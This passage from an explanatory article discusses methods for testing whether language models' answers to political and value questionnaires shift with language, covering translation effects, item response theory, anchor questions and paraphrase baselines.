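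The direction of the shift depends on the questionnaire, so these results are better evidence that models answer political questions differently in Spanish and English than that Spanish moves any particular model left or right. Assigning a model an identity also changed the shifts. Qwen-2.5 had no robust shifts on the Political Compass without an identity, but had some under four of five identities taken from Argentine politics.

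The two tests may agree more than the official results suggest. On the reworded Political Compass, as on the IDRlabs test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved left in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 did not move right. The official English wording may be unusual, but two tests are too few to establish this.

The study has no human reference population, so it can't show whether the Spanish answers came closer to those of Spaniards, Argentines or any other Spanish speakers. Round-trip translation can change a statement's meaning as well as its wording, and it left nine English statements unchanged. The models also answered the official and reworded questionnaires in separate sessions, so Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not treat the changes within English as pure effects of wording.

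### The same problem in tests of ability

Researchers can study translation effects more easily when questions have correct answers. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard did so in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which covers 250 maths problems in 11 languages and 400 knowledge questions in seven. About 100 models answered each set, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. In the simplest version of item response theory, the probability that a model answers correctly is

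P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question.

A translated question may be harder just because the models are worse at the language in general. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues anchored the comparison on the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. If these anchor questions are 0.5 units harder in German than in English, and another question is 1.7 units harder, the shift specific to that question is 1.2 units.

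On average, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of the knowledge questions behaved differently from their English versions. For the knowledge questions, the rate was 21% in Spanish and 22% in French, but 69% in Swahili. These percentages leave out the anchors. If they are counted as stable, the averages over all the questions fall to about 36% and 24%. The study did not include reworded English questions, so it doesn't show how many questions would differ between two versions in the same language.

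Translation errors are harder to detect in questions about values than in maths problems. If a model solves most maths problems in Swahili but fails on one that it solves in English, it is natural to suspect the translation of that problem. If a model gives a more religious answer in Turkish than in English, there is no correct answer to check it against, so the difference may come from a faulty translation or may be the effect the researcher wants to measure.

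Anchor questions cannot show whether a shift shared by all the questions comes from the model's expressed values or from the wording. Suppose a model answers five questions about religion on a ten-point scale, and four of its answers are 1 point higher in Turkish and the fifth is 3 points higher. The extra 2 points on the fifth question suggest a problem with its translation. The shared rise of 1 point could mean that the model expresses more religious views in Turkish, or that it favours a Turkish scale label used in all five questions. Using the first four questions as anchors would remove that rise in either case.

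A test for differential item functioning also assumes that the questions measure a common underlying attitude. That is doubtful for models, since Libovický and Williams and colleagues found that models' answers to different questions do not correlate as people's do. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same items in Chinese and English, but does not present the differences as differential item functioning, because it does not adjust for an underlying trait.

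### Several wordings in every language

Unlike most survey respondents, a model can answer every version of a question. Researchers can therefore write several wordings in each language and check whether the answers vary more between languages than within them. Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio similarly compares variation across wordings with variation across models.

Suppose a model accepts four English wordings of a statement in 40%, 46%, 52% and 58% of its replies, and four Turkish wordings in 55%, 61%, 67% and 73%. The averages are 49% and 64%, a difference of 15 points. A researcher who tested only one wording per language could have found acceptance anywhere from 3 points lower in Turkish to 33 points higher.

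If s² is the variance between wordings in each language and W is the number of wordings, the standard error of the difference is

√(s²/W + s²/W) = √(60/4 + 60/4) ≈ 5.5 points.

The shift is 2.7 times its standard error, so the choice of wording is unlikely to explain all of it. The variance already includes the random variation between replies. With many languages, a researcher can subtract s²/W from the variance of the language averages to estimate the variation that language adds. Estimates from four wordings of one statement are rough, so a study needs to combine them over many questions.

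*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) applies a version of this design to the reasoning that models write before answering. For each question, it measures how similar a model's reasoning is for two English wordings, then subtracts the average similarity between English and the other languages. Before generating the paraphrases, the researchers fixed the comparison and the smallest difference that would count on two of the three benchmarks, so they could not choose a threshold to suit the results.

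*Apples to Apples?* (2026) raises an objection to using paraphrases as a baseline. Someone writing a paraphrase has more freedom to depart from the original than a translator does. If two English paraphrases differ more in meaning than a question and its translation do, the baseline will be too demanding and may hide a real language effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by producing the wordings in the same way in every language and having native speakers check that they mean the same thing.

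Back-translated English is another possible control, because it has been translated but is still in English. Won and Hu used it for their questions about interpersonal problems. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) applies the idea to training by comparing an English model trained on ordinary text with one trained on the same text translated into Spanish and back. Any gap between them on English benchmarks should come mainly from phrasing, though translation errors may also have removed some information.

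English needs as many wordings as the other languages, since rewording the Political Compass seems to have had its largest effect in English. Translations of a single English sentence may also share its ambiguities, so it is better to translate several English versions. Huang and colleagues varied the wording of their questions within each language, but scale labels that repeat throughout a questionnaire need alternatives too. Otherwise, a label such as *extrem* will affect every German version in the same way.
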